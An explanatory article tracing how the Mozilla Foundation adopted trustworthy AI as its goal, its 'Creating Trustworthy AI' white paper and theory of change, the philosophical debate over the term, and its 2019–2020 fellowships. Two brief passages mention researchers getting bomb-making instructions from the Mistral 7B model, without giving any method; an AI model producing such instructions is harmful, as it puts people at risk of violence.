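# How the Mozilla Foundation made trustworthy AI the theme of its fellowships, 2019–2020

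## Why did the Mozilla Foundation choose AI as its main issue?

The Mozilla Foundation is an American nonprofit founded in 2003. It grew out of an open source software project that began in 1998, and it owns the Mozilla Corporation, the company that makes the Firefox web browser. The Corporation does the market-based work, while the Foundation does what Mozilla calls movement building, which in practice means publishing research, running campaigns, funding people and projects, and holding an annual festival, MozFest. In November 2018 the Foundation chose AI as the main subject of this work, and it spent most of 2019 deciding what it wanted to change about AI.

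Since 2016 the Mozilla Foundation had described its cause as internet health. Mozilla (2019) listed five issues under that name: privacy and security, decentralization, openness, digital inclusion, and web literacy. The Foundation hoped that public concern for the internet would grow the way concern for the environment had grown over fifty years.

A Mozilla fellow is someone the Foundation supports for a fixed term to work on part of this. Mozilla's fellows included policymakers in Kenya, journalists in Brazil and engineers in Germany, and it expected them to design products, run campaigns or influence policy. Some spend the term at a host organization, such as a nonprofit.

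The Mozilla Foundation uses "impact goal" to mean a specific ambition that focuses its programs for three to five years and gives it a way to measure them. A theory of change is a map from activities to short-term outcomes, long-term outcomes and a final goal, with reasons why each step should lead to the next. Mark Surman, then the Foundation's executive director, gave an example on its site in August 2019. If the long-term outcome is that people have more control over AI, an earlier outcome might be that governments require data trusts, which are bodies that manage data on behalf of the people who supply it.

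Nearly all the evidence comes from Mozilla itself, much of it from Surman's blog, so the reasons below are the ones Mozilla chose to give.

### From a theme to a goal

The Foundation already had a common theme in 2018, "your data and you", and had devoted more than half of its program resources to it. Staff and partners liked having a theme, liked data as the topic, and wanted the investment to continue after 2018. But they and the Foundation's funders also wanted to know what the focus on data meant for the work and what it should achieve. A shared topic did not give them a way to judge whether the work had succeeded.

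An evaluation of the programs from 2016 to 2018 supported the same conclusion. Its main lesson was that the existing theory of change was too broad and that the programs needed specific, measurable direction, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Foundation/AI*, a wiki page with a timeline of the whole process. The timeline presents the impact goal as the response to the evaluation, but the evaluation is dated September 2018, and the Mozilla Foundation's *Foundation/ImpactGoal* says the search for a goal began in the middle of that year. The evaluation probably confirmed what people inside the foundation already thought.

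Besides measurement, the Foundation wanted to give allies something concrete to work on together and to change the tone of its public message from fear to ambition and, eventually, to "winning".

### Four candidates, five criteria

The search ran from July to November 2018. It began with a draft of five to ten statements of what the Foundation might achieve. Staff, fellows and outside partners added to them until there were more than a dozen, and the Foundation then took the question to a strategy retreat, to MozFest and to the program committee of its board. Four options survived. In substance, the Mozilla Foundation described them like this:

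- Better machine decision making: people understand when machines are making decisions for them, work alongside the machines, and have a way to fix mistakes.
- Online ad economy: nobody uses what people click on, look at or buy to influence or manipulate them without their consent.
- Respect online: women and gender minorities can share opinions, ideas and content without being afraid.
- Digital bodies: all people control the digital copies of their face, voice and DNA.

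The Mozilla Foundation chose the first option. It was also the broadest of the four, and work under it included parts of the other options. Surman's first steps for 2019 included a campaign around the European elections that covered the transparency of political ads. The Mozilla Foundation (2020) also kept a list of AI work on its wiki that includes *Stealing Ur Feelings*, an augmented reality video about facial recognition on smartphones, which would have fit equally well under the digital bodies option.

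The Foundation judged the options by ambition, winability, momentum, resonance and fit. How well did AI do, on the reasons Mozilla itself gave?

The test of ambition was whether the work would make a real difference, set off further changes and reach many people or many parts of the world, and AI was the strongest option on this test. *Foundation/AITheoryofChange*, the Mozilla Foundation's planning page for the next stage, says the foundation chose AI because it is the next generation of computing and internet technology. Surman added in April 2019 that how AI turned out would have a huge effect on whether people lived in a healthy digital environment at all, a claim that would be harder to make for the other three options.

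The case for AI was weak on winability, which covered where Mozilla was likely to succeed, what success depended on, how much of that Mozilla could influence, and whether a partial success would still be worthwhile. The Foundation offered little more than a belief that the goal would provide clear milestones. It had none in November 2018, and its plan put off defining outcomes until the first half of 2019, so it chose the field before working out which part of it was winnable.

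The momentum criterion was whether allies were already working on the problem, and they were. Surman wrote in May 2019 that momentum on AI was growing across the movement. Some at Mozilla saw this as a reason against choosing AI, since a field full of allies might not need another organization.

To judge resonance, the Foundation asked whether the public already knew of the issue and cared about it. Surman thought people did know of AI, mostly from science fiction, and saw it either as an existential threat or as a cure for everything. Mozilla thought it could add some nuance to that debate by asking tough questions. The phrase "better machine decision making" did not resonate as the subject itself did, and Mozilla later dropped it.

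Fit meant how well an issue matched Mozilla's principles, expertise, brand and existing programs. The programs supported the case for AI, because staff could point to three years of related work. Technology was a weaker point. Mozilla had two open source projects in the area, Deep Speech and Common Voice, and Surman called its work on AI technology "modest at this point". He argued that this was a reason to choose AI, because Mozilla could do only so much about it by writing code and should therefore work through allies, which was the purpose of the Foundation's movement building.

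The Foundation published five reasons for choosing AI. Two of them, Mozilla's power to set the agenda on AI and the chance to build on existing work, relate to the subject itself. The other three, more collaboration with allies, clearer messages to the public and measurable milestones, are advantages of any specific goal and would have applied equally to one on online ads. Mozilla's public planning page explains why AI was a reasonable choice much more fully than why it beat the alternatives. The comparison of the four options went into a separate brief.

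### Sixty percent for one goal

The Foundation planned to put about 60 percent of its program resources into the goal and keep about 40 percent for what it called a long tail of other internet health issues. In 2018, "your data and you" had received roughly the same share as the new goal would. The Foundation was therefore changing its main subject and promising to define results, but it was not concentrating its resources more than before, at least on paper.

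The 60 percent figure became a Foundation target for the year. The first objective in the Mozilla Foundation's *Foundation/2019/OKRs* (objectives and key results, a common format for such targets) is to build momentum for better machine decision making, and the figure is its only key result. Surman was responsible for the objective. The key result measures what the Foundation puts in, so the Foundation could meet it without any company changing how it used AI.

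The number was also less precise than it looks. Another passage on the same planning page gives it as 50 to 60 percent of "fellows, campaigns and other program resources", with no rule for counting a fellow whose project only partly involves AI. In January 2020 the Foundation gave the figure as 60 percent of its internet health programs. The wiki page on AI later described the share as "a significant portion", and the Mozilla Foundation's *Internet Health* page describes it as "the majority of our resources".

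### Who decided

After reviewing the final analyses, the Foundation's executive team agreed on a recommendation, which went to the board on November 15, 2018. The Foundation's timeline lists discussion and feedback from the board that day, but no vote. The public announcement came the same month in a blog post, "Slowing Down, Asking Questions, Looking Ahead". Surman credits the post to "my colleague Ashley", meaning Ashley Boyd, who was responsible for the Foundation's revenue and reach objectives in 2019.

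Boyd also led the next phase, which began in January 2019 and consisted of expert interviews, a literature review and a first attempt to fit the goal into the theory of change. When the board met again in early February, it liked a document in which every team had listed its current and planned work on AI. After the meeting, the executives recorded a correction in the Mozilla Foundation's staff bulletin *Foundation/Weekly Priorities/2019-02-25* (2019). They would call the objective a "theme" instead of an "impact" and spend the first half of the year working out how to describe the impact. The 60 percent did not change. For the moment, the Foundation had another theme much like the one its partners had found too vague.

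After that meeting, Boyd led the work on what the programs would do about AI in 2019, and Surman led the work on the experts and the theory of change. The planning page lists Surman as "Accountable" for the second project and Sam Burton as "Responsible", meaning that Burton ran the work and Surman answered for the result. Burton was the Foundation's director of insights. According to FutureEverything's *Profile*, her team produced the *Internet Health Report*, Mozilla's publication on the state of the internet. Surman and the board were the decision makers.

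The Foundation started work before the theory was ready. In March 2019, Surman described the approach as a repeating cycle of taking action, reflecting and bringing in allies. This allowed experience to shape the goal, but it also meant that the Foundation was choosing projects for the theme several months before it knew what the theme was meant to achieve.

### Why consumer technology?

The literature review was meant to identify the ten biggest challenges that machine decision making posed to internet health, the terms others used for the subject, the laws governments were proposing, and the existing ethical guidelines and how people had received them. The Foundation planned to seek out experts from Africa, South America and Asia, people who worked on gender equity, and technical specialists for the interviews. By April, Surman and colleagues had spoken with nearly 100 AI experts and activists.

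Some of the doubt about choosing AI came from within the Mozilla Foundation. "Our thinking around AI", a first-person post that the foundation published in late 2020, begins "Early on, I wasn't convinced". The writer thought AI was not a natural fit because Mozilla's products did not depend on it. The field also looked full, since AI was already the fashionable topic at many organizations and most of the problems seemed to have somebody working on them.

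The interviews changed the writer's mind. Plenty of public interest, policy and research groups worked on AI, but few of them talked about AI in consumer products, even though companies like Amazon, Apple, Google, Facebook and Microsoft were among the biggest developers of AI and sold such products or gave them away. There were too few watchdogs to check whether these companies kept their promises about ethical AI. The writer reports hearing this "over and over again".

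This is a decent answer to the crowding objection, although the evidence for the gap is Mozilla's own account of what its interviewees said. It answers the objection about fit only indirectly. Mozilla had little AI of its own, but it had a consumer audience, campaigns aimed at technology companies, and a buyer's guide, *Privacy Not Included*, to which it could add products that used AI.

Surman explained the choice in April 2019. Consumer technology meant general purpose internet products and services for a wide audience and personal use, such as social networks, search engines, online shops, home assistants, smartphones, fitness trackers and self-driving cars. Surman's examples of what goes wrong were image searches for "doctor" that mostly return white doctors because the training data is biased, and YouTube recommendations that grow increasingly extreme because the system is designed mainly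 to keep people watching. Surman argued that in both cases people inside companies had made choices that they could make differently.

The post also lists the issues Mozilla would leave to others: biased facial recognition used by police and immigration authorities, software that sorts job applicants unfairly, and AI for military killing. Surman called protecting rights in these areas critical, but thought that AI Now in the United States and AlgorithmWatch in Europe were already handling them and that Mozilla "taking a lead in these areas wouldn't add much".

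The main tradeoff is that the decision excluded uses of AI in which a single mistake can take away a person's job, liberty or life. The late 2020 post concedes that a YouTube recommendation may do less harm than the refusal of a loan, but argues that a very large number of recommendations can shape political systems and people's sense of reality. The post also expects pressure from consumers to spread. Customers would ask for changes, companies would make them, and the improved products would become models for policy. The post offers this as a hope, and whether companies respond that way is an empirical question. Mozilla did not always exclude the high-stakes uses, since its general statement on why AI threatens internet health cites software that decides whether someone qualifies for a loan.

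In April, Surman said the choice of AI was "90% decided" and asked readers what Mozilla might be missing. By the middle of May, Surman said it was the one thing Mozilla had decided so far.

### Agency, accountability and a new name

The Foundation still needed a goal within consumer technology. In April, Surman was considering five: helping people question or opt out of automated decisions, acting as a watchdog over companies, pushing for open source software and training data, concentrating on one region such as Europe, or defending rights like privacy and free expression in general. The planners soon dropped the regional option because they thought geography was better decided within individual programs.

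In May, Surman published the remaining four as outcomes and asked for public comment until May 26. *Accountability* meant that citizens and governments would hold companies to account for AI that discriminates, abuses data or hurts people, and that companies would then compete to look trustworthy. *Agency* meant that people would understand when machines decide for them and could shape, question or refuse the decision, which is almost the same as the previous autumn's definition of better machine decision making. *Rights* covered privacy, free expression and non-discrimination, above all for vulnerable groups. *Open source* meant more open tools, models and datasets, so that AI development would spread beyond the big companies.

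The board took up the question in July, at a retreat in Berlin. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Foundation/Weekly Priorities/2019-07-08* (2019), Surman also brought board members and outside partners together there for two days of talks on AI. In an August post, Surman reported that the board had agreed on the long-term focus. The goal was that "in a world of AI, consumer technology enriches the lives of human beings". It had two long-term outcomes: agency, meaning that people are in control, and accountability, meaning that companies face real penalties when their AI causes harm. Surman credited the choice of these two outcomes to the consultations with Mozilla's community. In the post, Surman did not explain why open source was dropped, even though it was the option closest to Mozilla's own history.

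By then the Foundation had also renamed its goal from "better machine decision making" to "trustworthy AI". Surman had explained in May that the old name was out of step with how everyone else framed the issue. He agreed that "AI" was overhyped, but argued that an organization that wants to shape a debate has to use the same word as the people in it. The Foundation considered the words others used for good AI ("ethical", "responsible", "healthy") and chose "trustworthy", the term used by the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI. It defined trustworthy AI as AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust", designed with privacy, transparency and human well-being as key considerations, and with accountability for any harm.

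Summer 2019 is a better date for the name "trustworthy AI" than March 2019, the date in the Foundation's timeline. Surman still used "better machine decision making" throughout his posts from March and early April. At the end of July, the Mozilla Foundation's *Foundation/Weekly Priorities/2019-07-29* (2019) lists next steps on "healthy AI". "Trustworthy AI" appears in Surman's August post, and by September 23 it was the title of the first objective in the Mozilla Foundation's *Foundation/Weekly Priorities/2019-09-23* (2019).

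The theory of change took longer than planned. The Foundation first meant to finish it by June 2019, in time for the second half of the year, and then by October. In August, Surman still described the full version, with its short-term and medium-term outcomes, as the next step. The Foundation released a draft for public comment in May 2020, together with the first version of its white paper.

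## What does the white paper "Creating Trustworthy AI" argue?

Becca Ricks, a researcher at Mozilla, wrote the white paper with Mark Surman and contributions from other staff. Mozilla released the final version on December 15, 2020, seven months after the draft. In the launch post, Surman described it as "more like an action plan" than a traditional piece of research. It collects problems and ideas from Mozilla's conversations with people in the field, and it proposes code to write, projects to fund and laws to pass. Mozilla intended it as the blueprint for the Foundation's research, advocacy and grantmaking.

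### What public comment changed

For the consultation, Mozilla borrowed the "request for comment", a format engineers have long used to settle internet standards such as those for email. In *Request for comment*, Surman laid out three steps. People would comment on the draft until September 2020. By November, Mozilla's insights team would map who was already working on trustworthy AI. Mozilla would then look for work to support or join, and update the paper by the end of the year.

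After about two months, the Foundation summarized the early comments in Mozilla's *AI white paper reflecting on the feedback we've received so far* (2020). Some readers could not tell which products counted as consumer technology. Others wanted racial justice to be more prominent and thought the draft relied too much on Western examples. Machine learning specialists complained that the draft sometimes confused transparency (disclosing how a system was built or what it does) with explainability (being able to explain why a model made a particular prediction). The most basic complaint was that the draft assumed people should build AI and then improve it, when some systems may never be fit to use.

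In the same post, Mozilla thanked nine outside organizations, including the European Commission and the Panoptykon Foundation, and 18 current and former Mozilla fellows, who made up two thirds of the list.

Surman later said the comments had led to clearer definitions, more attention to racial justice, and a wider range of geographic, racial and gender viewpoints. The range of viewpoints widened only partly, since the final version still warns that many of its examples come from the EU and the US. He did not mention the complaints about technical accuracy or about AI that nobody should build.

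In April 2019, Surman had left unfair hiring software to other groups. The final paper's new definition of consumer technology includes hiring platforms and algorithmic lending, which brings back into scope two uses of AI that can decide whether someone gets a job or a loan.

### What counts as AI, and as trustworthy?

Mozilla defines AI as "everything from algorithms and automation to complex, responsive machine learning systems", plus "the social actors involved in maintaining those systems". This definition is broad enough to include a simple rule for sorting search results. Mozilla concedes that "AI" has become a fuzzy term.

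The paper keeps the phrase "demonstrably worthy of trust" from the 2019 definition of trustworthy AI and now defines it as technology that "considers accountability, agency, and individual and collective well-being". The word "collective" fits the paper's conclusion, where Mozilla asks readers to consider AI's effects on society as well as its harms to individuals.

The paper mostly excludes government surveillance, police facial recognition and automated weapons. One reason is the division of labor from 2019, in which Mozilla leaves it to other groups, now including the ACLU and Amnesty International, to watch governments. Ricks and Surman add that people often get used to a technology as consumers before governments adopt it. If so, better consumer products could also lead to better public ones.

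The second reason applies well to some cases. Amazon sold Ring video doorbells to households, and Ring shared data from them with police departments, so a campaign about the doorbells also addressed policing. The reason doesn't apply well to automated weapons, which aren't household products.

### Seven challenges

In the launch post, Surman counts eight challenges, but the paper has seven. He may have counted one twice, since it covers both workers and the environment. Mozilla's other writing includes a concrete example of each challenge. The last two examples come from *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI* (Surman, Bdeir and colleagues, 2024), Mozilla's later update to the paper.

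- **Monopoly and centralization:** only a handful of companies have the resources to build AI, Mozilla argues. When governments wanted to trace the contacts of people with COVID-19, they turned to Google and Apple.
- **Data privacy and governance:** companies often develop AI by collecting, storing and sharing people's data in invasive ways. The Ring doorbells are an example.
- **Bias and discrimination:** systems reproduce the prejudices in their data and design, as in Surman's example of image searches for "doctor".
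- **Accountability and transparency:** outsiders often cannot see how a system works. Mozilla had to campaign for Facebook and other platforms to open up data on whom political advertisers target.
- **Industry norms:** harm can follow from ordinary habits of product development. If a team sets its threshold for success at 99.99 percent, Mozilla points out, it has accepted in advance that the system will fail 0.01 percent of people. On a service with a billion users, that is 100,000 people.
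- **Exploitation of workers and the environment:** AI depends on human labor that users rarely see, such as that of people in India and the Philippines who label data.
- **Safety and security:** people can turn AI to harmful ends. In 2023, researchers found that users could get bomb-making instructions from Mistral 7B, a language model from the French startup Mistral AI.

Monopoly differs from the other six problems because it also limits who can address them. If only a few companies can build AI, everyone else has to persuade or force those companies to act.

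### From one goal to sixteen outcomes

The final goal is still the one the board agreed on in 2019, that consumer technology "enriches the lives of human beings". This is close to what the Mozilla Manifesto, the organization's statement of principles, has said the internet should do since 2007. Below the goal are the two principles, agency and accountability. In Mozilla's *Introduction to the Theory of Change*, Ricks and Surman call agency proactive because designers have to build it into a product from the start. They call accountability defensive because some companies will cause harm anyway and someone must be able to respond.

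Four medium-term outcomes are supposed to produce agency and accountability. Each has a lever, meaning an area in which people can push for change, and Mozilla lists four short-term outcomes under each lever:

| Lever | Medium-term outcome | Short-term outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Industry norms | People who build AI increasingly use trustworthy AI guidelines and technologies | Best practices emerge; employers seek staff with trustworthy AI training; people whom the industry has shut out help design AI; investment and procurement increase |
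| New technology and products | Early adopters embrace trustworthy products and services | Developers get more basic building blocks; more products include transparency as a feature; entrepreneurs find other business models and investors back them; artists and journalists help people imagine and criticize AI |
| Consumer demand | Consumers choose trustworthy products, and demand them where none exist | Products serve people whom the market has ignored; consumers choose on the basis of information about trustworthiness; citizens put pressure on companies; more civil society groups take up the cause |
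| Regulation and incentives | New and existing laws make AI more trustworthy | Governments gain the vision and skills to regulate; authorities enforce existing laws, such as the EU's data protection law, more widely; regulators get the data and expertise to inspect AI; governments fund trustworthy AI |

The levers depend on each other. A shopper can choose a more trustworthy smart speaker only if someone sells one and someone has published information about it. A developer who wants to build one needs components, money and some prospect of customers. Regulators cannot enforce a rule against discrimination unless they can inspect the systems it covers.

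The sixteen outcomes are a sensible account of what would need to happen, but a weak way to measure progress. None has a number or a date, and many rely on words like "more", "increasingly" or "growing", even though the Foundation had wanted a goal partly so that it could measure its work. Ricks and Surman also rightly stress that no one organization could achieve all of this, so even a clear success on one outcome would not show what Mozilla had contributed.

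### Does the Firefox story carry over?

To show that the levers reinforce each other, Ricks and Surman use the example of the early 2000s, when Microsoft's Internet Explorer dominated the web. Regulators restrained Microsoft from using Windows to give its browser a monopoly. Open source developers made Firefox, which supported common web standards. Web developers then wrote for those standards, so applications like Gmail and Facebook worked on any computer. Consumers moved to the new browsers and applications.

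Each lever appears once in this story, and any one alone might have failed. Firefox would have been of little use if most websites had worked only in Internet Explorer, and web developers had little reason to follow the standards until enough people used browsers that supported them. Mozilla is describing its own greatest success, so it probably gives Firefox generous credit, but the logic is sound.

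The main difference between AI and browsers is the cost of building a rival. Programmers could write a browser without a giant data center or a store of personal data, and each extra copy cost almost nothing. Surman and colleagues explain in the 2024 update that the chips used to train large language models can cost $30,000 each, and that a model like GPT-4 needs thousands of them. At that price, a thousand chips cost $30 million, as much as Mozilla invested in 2023 to create Mozilla.ai, its AI startup. Surman and colleagues warn that if only Microsoft, Google and the companies those two back can afford the chips, more trustworthy systems "will never get off the ground".

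Data is another obstacle. The big technology companies have spent years stockpiling data about their users that a newcomer does not have. A new browser did not face this problem, because it could display the same web pages as the old one from the first day.

Part of the comparison still holds, because not everyone needs to train a model from scratch. By early 2024, developers could download hundreds of open models, and Mozilla had released llamafile, which packs a language model into a single file that runs on a laptop. A small team adapting one of these models is in a somewhat similar position to the early Firefox developers. But someone still has to pay for the original training, and a company that releases an open model can decide not to release its next one.

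The levers probably do reinforce each other in AI, but their relative importance would have to differ from what it was with browsers. Once regulators had acted on browsers, a good free product could bring about much of the change. With AI, governments may have to pay for some of the computing power as well as restrain the dominant companies, and Surman and colleagues do ask for public funding of this kind. The 2020 paper lists government investment only as the last of its sixteen outcomes.

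"Creating Trustworthy AI" cites Gmail and Facebook as signs that the web had become open again, but Google and Facebook are now among the companies whose power over AI worries Mozilla. Defeating one monopoly did not prevent others from forming, and the open web helped them grow.

### Can AI be trustworthy at all?

Mozilla took the word "trustworthy" from the European Union's expert group, which some critics thought should never have used it. The group's guidelines of April 8, 2019 called for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, according to a summary by TALP (2019), a language technology center in Barcelona. Within a day, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and one of the group's 52 members, had attacked the guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he called them a compromise of which he was "not proud", but still the best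 document in the world on the subject. Haggstrom (2019) shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. He had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out.

Metzinger called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He added that good, robust AI can help an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically more effectively. He also thought that industry had invented the idea as marketing.

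Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, explains the philosophy behind the first point. Many philosophers distinguish trust from reliance. You rely on a shelf to hold your books, and if it collapses you are disappointed. If a friend breaks a promise, you may feel betrayed because you had counted on the friend's goodwill or sense of obligation. AI has neither, so on this view people can rely on it but cannot trust it. Freiman worries that calling AI trustworthy encourages people to assign responsibility to machines, which nobody can hold responsible, and to excuse the humans involved.

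One of the two main replies is that trusting a technology really means trusting the people behind it, as when someone who crosses a bridge trusts the people who built and maintain it. The other comes from Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), who argue in *Keep trusting!* that trust in AI and trust between people are separate notions with a common core. They find "trustworthy" useful because, unlike "reliable", it covers the ethical side of how people design and use a system.

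Mozilla's definition answers the conceptual objection fairly well, though Mozilla didn't write it as a reply to Metzinger. Its definition of AI includes the people who maintain the systems, and the principle of accountability makes companies responsible, as the critics want. Someone who dislikes the term "trustworthy AI" could replace it with "AI from companies that others can hold to account" and change little of the plan.

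One practical objection is that a company could sell a private, transparent product and misuse its other systems. This is hard to answer because Mozilla's only protection against it is accountability, which depends on laws and public pressure that "Creating Trustworthy AI" treats as unfinished work.

On marketing, Ricks and Surman warned of companies that engage in "trust washing". The word "demonstrably" is the best defense against this in their definition, but the definition does not specify who has to demonstrate what, or to whom. The EU group at least produced a checklist in July 2020, described in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. But developers fill it in themselves, so a company that wanted only the label could still give itself good marks.

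### What the 2024 update kept and revised

Mozilla published the update on February 22, 2024, again as version 0.9 for public comment. Surman and colleagues kept the principles of agency and accountability, along with the four levers. They describe trustworthy AI in almost the same words, as technology "built and deployed" in ways that support the two principles and advance individual and collective well-being. Mentioning deployment helps a little with Metzinger's practical point, since deployment covers what a company does with a system after building it.

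"Creating Trustworthy AI" (2020) included "generating demand" among consumers as a lever, which the update changed to the more modest "raising consumer awareness". According to the update, public concern about AI had grown, but there was still no wave of mainstream products that gave people a real choice. The original theory would predict this, because consumers can choose such products only if companies sell them.

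Some of the pressure on companies produced results, according to Mozilla. Slack added a blocking feature in July 2023 after a Mozilla-led campaign, and in September YouTube announced that it would give civil society researchers access to data. These concessions are useful but far from the market-wide shift that the theory of change describes.

The biggest revision concerns open source. The Foundation had considered it as a long-term outcome in 2019 and then dropped it. Surman and colleagues now call open source and broad market access "key ingredients" of agency and accountability. They explain that leading AI companies had stopped publishing their research and started selling access to their models, while big technology firms invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. When Mozilla announced the update, it described openness as the consistent theme across all four levers.

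The five challenges in the update reflect this change. They are the dominance of closed models, the failure of open source generative AI to reach the mainstream, a public debate stuck between optimists and doomers, basic problems with who builds AI and with what data, and laws that change more slowly than the technology. The update still mentions the working conditions of data labelers, but no longer gives them their own heading.

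By then Mozilla also had more at stake. It had founded Mozilla.ai, invested $4 million in young companies through its venture fund, and bought Fakespot, which uses AI to detect fraudulent product reviews. Because it builds open source AI and invests in startups, Mozilla has a commercial interest in rules that favor open source and small competitors. That doesn't make its argument wrong, and Mozilla acknowledges the main weakness. Openness alone does not make a model trustworthy, and Mistral 7B, the model that gave out bomb-making instructions, was open source.

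## How were the fellowships tied to the new goal?

Mozilla wanted the white paper to guide its grantmaking, but its fellowships began in 2011, nine years before the final version came out. That year, Mozilla and the Knight Foundation, an American funder of journalism, placed designers and technologists at news organizations including the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and Al Jazeera. Newsrooms were struggling on the web, and the fellows' job was to help them use it. Byrd and Rankin (2021) tell this history in the preface to an evaluation that the Mozilla Foundation commissioned.

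Over the next four years, Mozilla added fellowships and small grants in science and education. More than 130 researchers applied for three places in the first group of science fellows, and Mozilla added a fourth because the applicants were so strong. But in 2015, Mozilla admitted internally that journalism, education and science were not part of its mandate.

At about the same time, the Ford Foundation was looking for a technology organization that could find technologists to help civil society groups. Ford and Mozilla started the Open Web fellowships in 2015 and, according to Mozilla, placed six fellows in the first year. Ford wanted groups outside technology to see that net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, mattered to the people those groups served.

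The success of the Open Web fellowships led some people at Mozilla to suggest phasing out grants to organizations and funding only individuals. Colleagues and funders objected because some projects need a team, and the members of a team change. Mozilla kept its awards, which pay for projects, and in 2017 it merged the fellowship and award teams into Fellowships and Awards under one director.

### Three kinds of fellowship

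The newsroom and Open Web fellows each worked inside a host organization. The host gained technical expertise, and the fellow learned how advocacy works in practice.

From 2017, Mozilla increasingly paid people to carry out projects of their own. That year it created the tech policy fellowships, partly to bring people who had left government at the end of the Obama administration into civil society. Mozilla's *Seeking Fellows for a Better Internet*, the call for the following year, described these fellows as independent researchers who did not necessarily have a host. Strong candidates applied, but staff later said the program had lost track of its end goal and become "a bit agnostic" about which fields it worked in. According to the Mozilla Foundation, many fellows were also better at research than at mobilizing people, and working alone did not help with that.

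Senior fellows are experienced people who lead or guide a whole program, such as the Responsible Computer Science Challenge, which began in 2018 with $3.5 million to bring ethics into undergraduate courses. Besides receiving money from Mozilla, senior fellows help staff understand a field, shape the funding strategy and choose younger fellows.

All three models were still in use when AI became the theme. The program was also growing. Mozilla (2017) announced 15 fellows in science, advocacy and media, and the 2018–2019 group had 25. Matogoro (2019), a member of the next group, said it had 29 people from more than ten countries. Some staff said that for many years growth had seemed to be the only internal measure of the fellowships. A common theme gave the Foundation a chance to choose fellows for a purpose.

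### How the goal entered the program

The Foundation began by looking for organizations to host the fellows. Ford and Mozilla took applications until March 3, 2019, according to Opportunities for Africans, a site that reposts funding calls. They were "particularly interested" in groups whose work fit the goal of better machine decision making, but groups working on other parts of internet health could also apply.

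The Mozilla Foundation's *Fellowships Host Organizations 2019/20* presented the ten chosen host organizations under the AI theme. Some matched it closely. Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, wanted a fellow to help develop an accountability framework for AI in consumer products. Access Now, a human rights organization, offered its fellow the chance to work with a member of the European Union's expert group on AI. Others had different priorities. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights groups, listed data protection, surveillance and censorship, and did not mention AI.

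Mozilla expressed the same preference for AI in its call for fellows, which closed on April 8. It suggested that a fellow might study how disinformation spreads on Facebook, find blind spots in algorithms that detect cancer, or campaign for protection from invasive facial recognition. Only the Facebook example is clearly about consumer technology. Mozilla also invited scientists who wanted to bring open source practices into their research, which need not involve AI. The base stipend was $60,000 for researchers and activists and $90,000 for policy professionals, adjusted for location and other factors.

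Starting with a preference was sensible because the Foundation had not yet defined its goal, and a strict rule would have excluded people based on a guess. But a preference also let the selectors choose a good project on almost any topic.

Mozilla planned to use senior fellows to work out its policy agenda. In early 2019, Surman wanted them to ask how to use the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to influence AI, and whether platforms could become "info fiduciaries", companies with a legal duty to act in their users' interests. Richard Whitt, a technology policy expert and already a fellow, was working on something close to the second question. Through his project, GLIAnet, he aims to build web services around trustworthy fiduciaries and AI that individuals control.

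The Foundation also used fellows to make its case in public. Surman planned to pitch stories about fellows to the press and widely promote those who worked on AI. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Foundation/Weekly Priorities/2020-01-20* (2020), several fellows were due to join Mozilla's staff meeting in January 2020, including Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, and four of the Open Web fellows. But in the evaluation, recipients whose work did not fit Mozilla's current strategy often felt they got less attention and press.

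The objectives for 2020 tied the fellowships to the goal more tightly. In 2019, the only key result for AI had been the share of resources spent on it. For 2020, the Mozilla Foundation wanted to "test out" its theory of change, and it set these targets among others:

- 10 awards or fellowships for prototypes or other practical work on data stewardship, which means looking after data on behalf of the people it concerns
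- $3 million raised for large, multi-year data stewardship projects
- 25 collaborations with partners on projects that matched the theory's short-term outcomes
- 250 people and organizations taking part in the mapping of the field and commenting on the white paper

This was an improvement because each fellowship now had to contribute to a specific part of the theory. But the Foundation could still make ten awards without learning whether any form of data stewardship works.

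### Which came first, the fellows or the theory?

The fellows of 2019–2020 applied before Mozilla had written the version of its theory of change that covered AI, so they could not have followed it. Ford and Mozilla chose the hosts in the spring of 2019, while Surman was still asking the public what the goal should be. The Foundation was making its final selection of fellows in early August, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Foundation/Weekly Priorities/2019-08-05* (2019). Three weeks later, the executives' main priority was still to fit AI into the theory of change.

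The fellows began on October 1. Two weeks later, the executives were discussing a "current gap" between the organization's objectives and its theory of change, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Foundation/Weekly Priorities/2019-10-14* (2019). The draft white paper came out in May 2020, seven months into the ten-month fellowships.

By then the fellows were in a better position to comment on the theory than to follow it. The Foundation scheduled office hours on the paper for fellows and hosts on June 25 (Mozilla Foundation, *Foundation/Weekly Priorities/2020-06-22*, 2020), and it later thanked many fellows for their help. This shows that Mozilla consulted fellows, but not how much they changed the paper.

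### Ten Open Web fellows

About a third of the 2019–2020 cohort were in the Open Web track. The Siegel Family Endowment, another American funder, joined Ford in supporting them that year. The Mozilla Foundation described their projects as follows:

| Fellow | Host organization | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Harriet Kingaby | Consumers International | Unintended consequences of AI in advertising |
| Anouk Ruhaak | AlgorithmWatch | Data trusts, and a platform through which people can donate data |
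| Narrira Lemos de Souza | Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group | Misinformation and online targeting in Latin America, including the role of automated decisions |
| Francesco Lapenta | DataEthics, a European data ethics organization | A guide to good practice for AI in financial technology |
| Daniel Leufer | Access Now | Harmful myths about AI, and resources to counter them |
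| Aurum Linh | Digital Freedom Fund, which supports court cases on digital rights | Guides to help lawyers and technologists challenge harmful AI in court |
| Petra Molnar | EDRi | AI, biometrics and surveillance in the control of migration |
| Emmi Clay Bevensee | Anti-Defamation League | Open source tools against fascism and disinformation online |
| Leil Zahra Mortada | WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights | Removal of social media content in North Africa and West Asia |
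| Amelia Winger-Bearskin | Co-Creation Studio at MIT | A rubric for the ethical commitments on which software projects depend |

Six of the ten descriptions mention AI, machine learning or automated decisions. Ruhaak's counts as a seventh because AlgorithmWatch wanted donated data partly to study recommender systems. But Surman had planned to focus these hosted fellowships heavily on AI in consumer technology, which is a stricter standard than mentioning AI.

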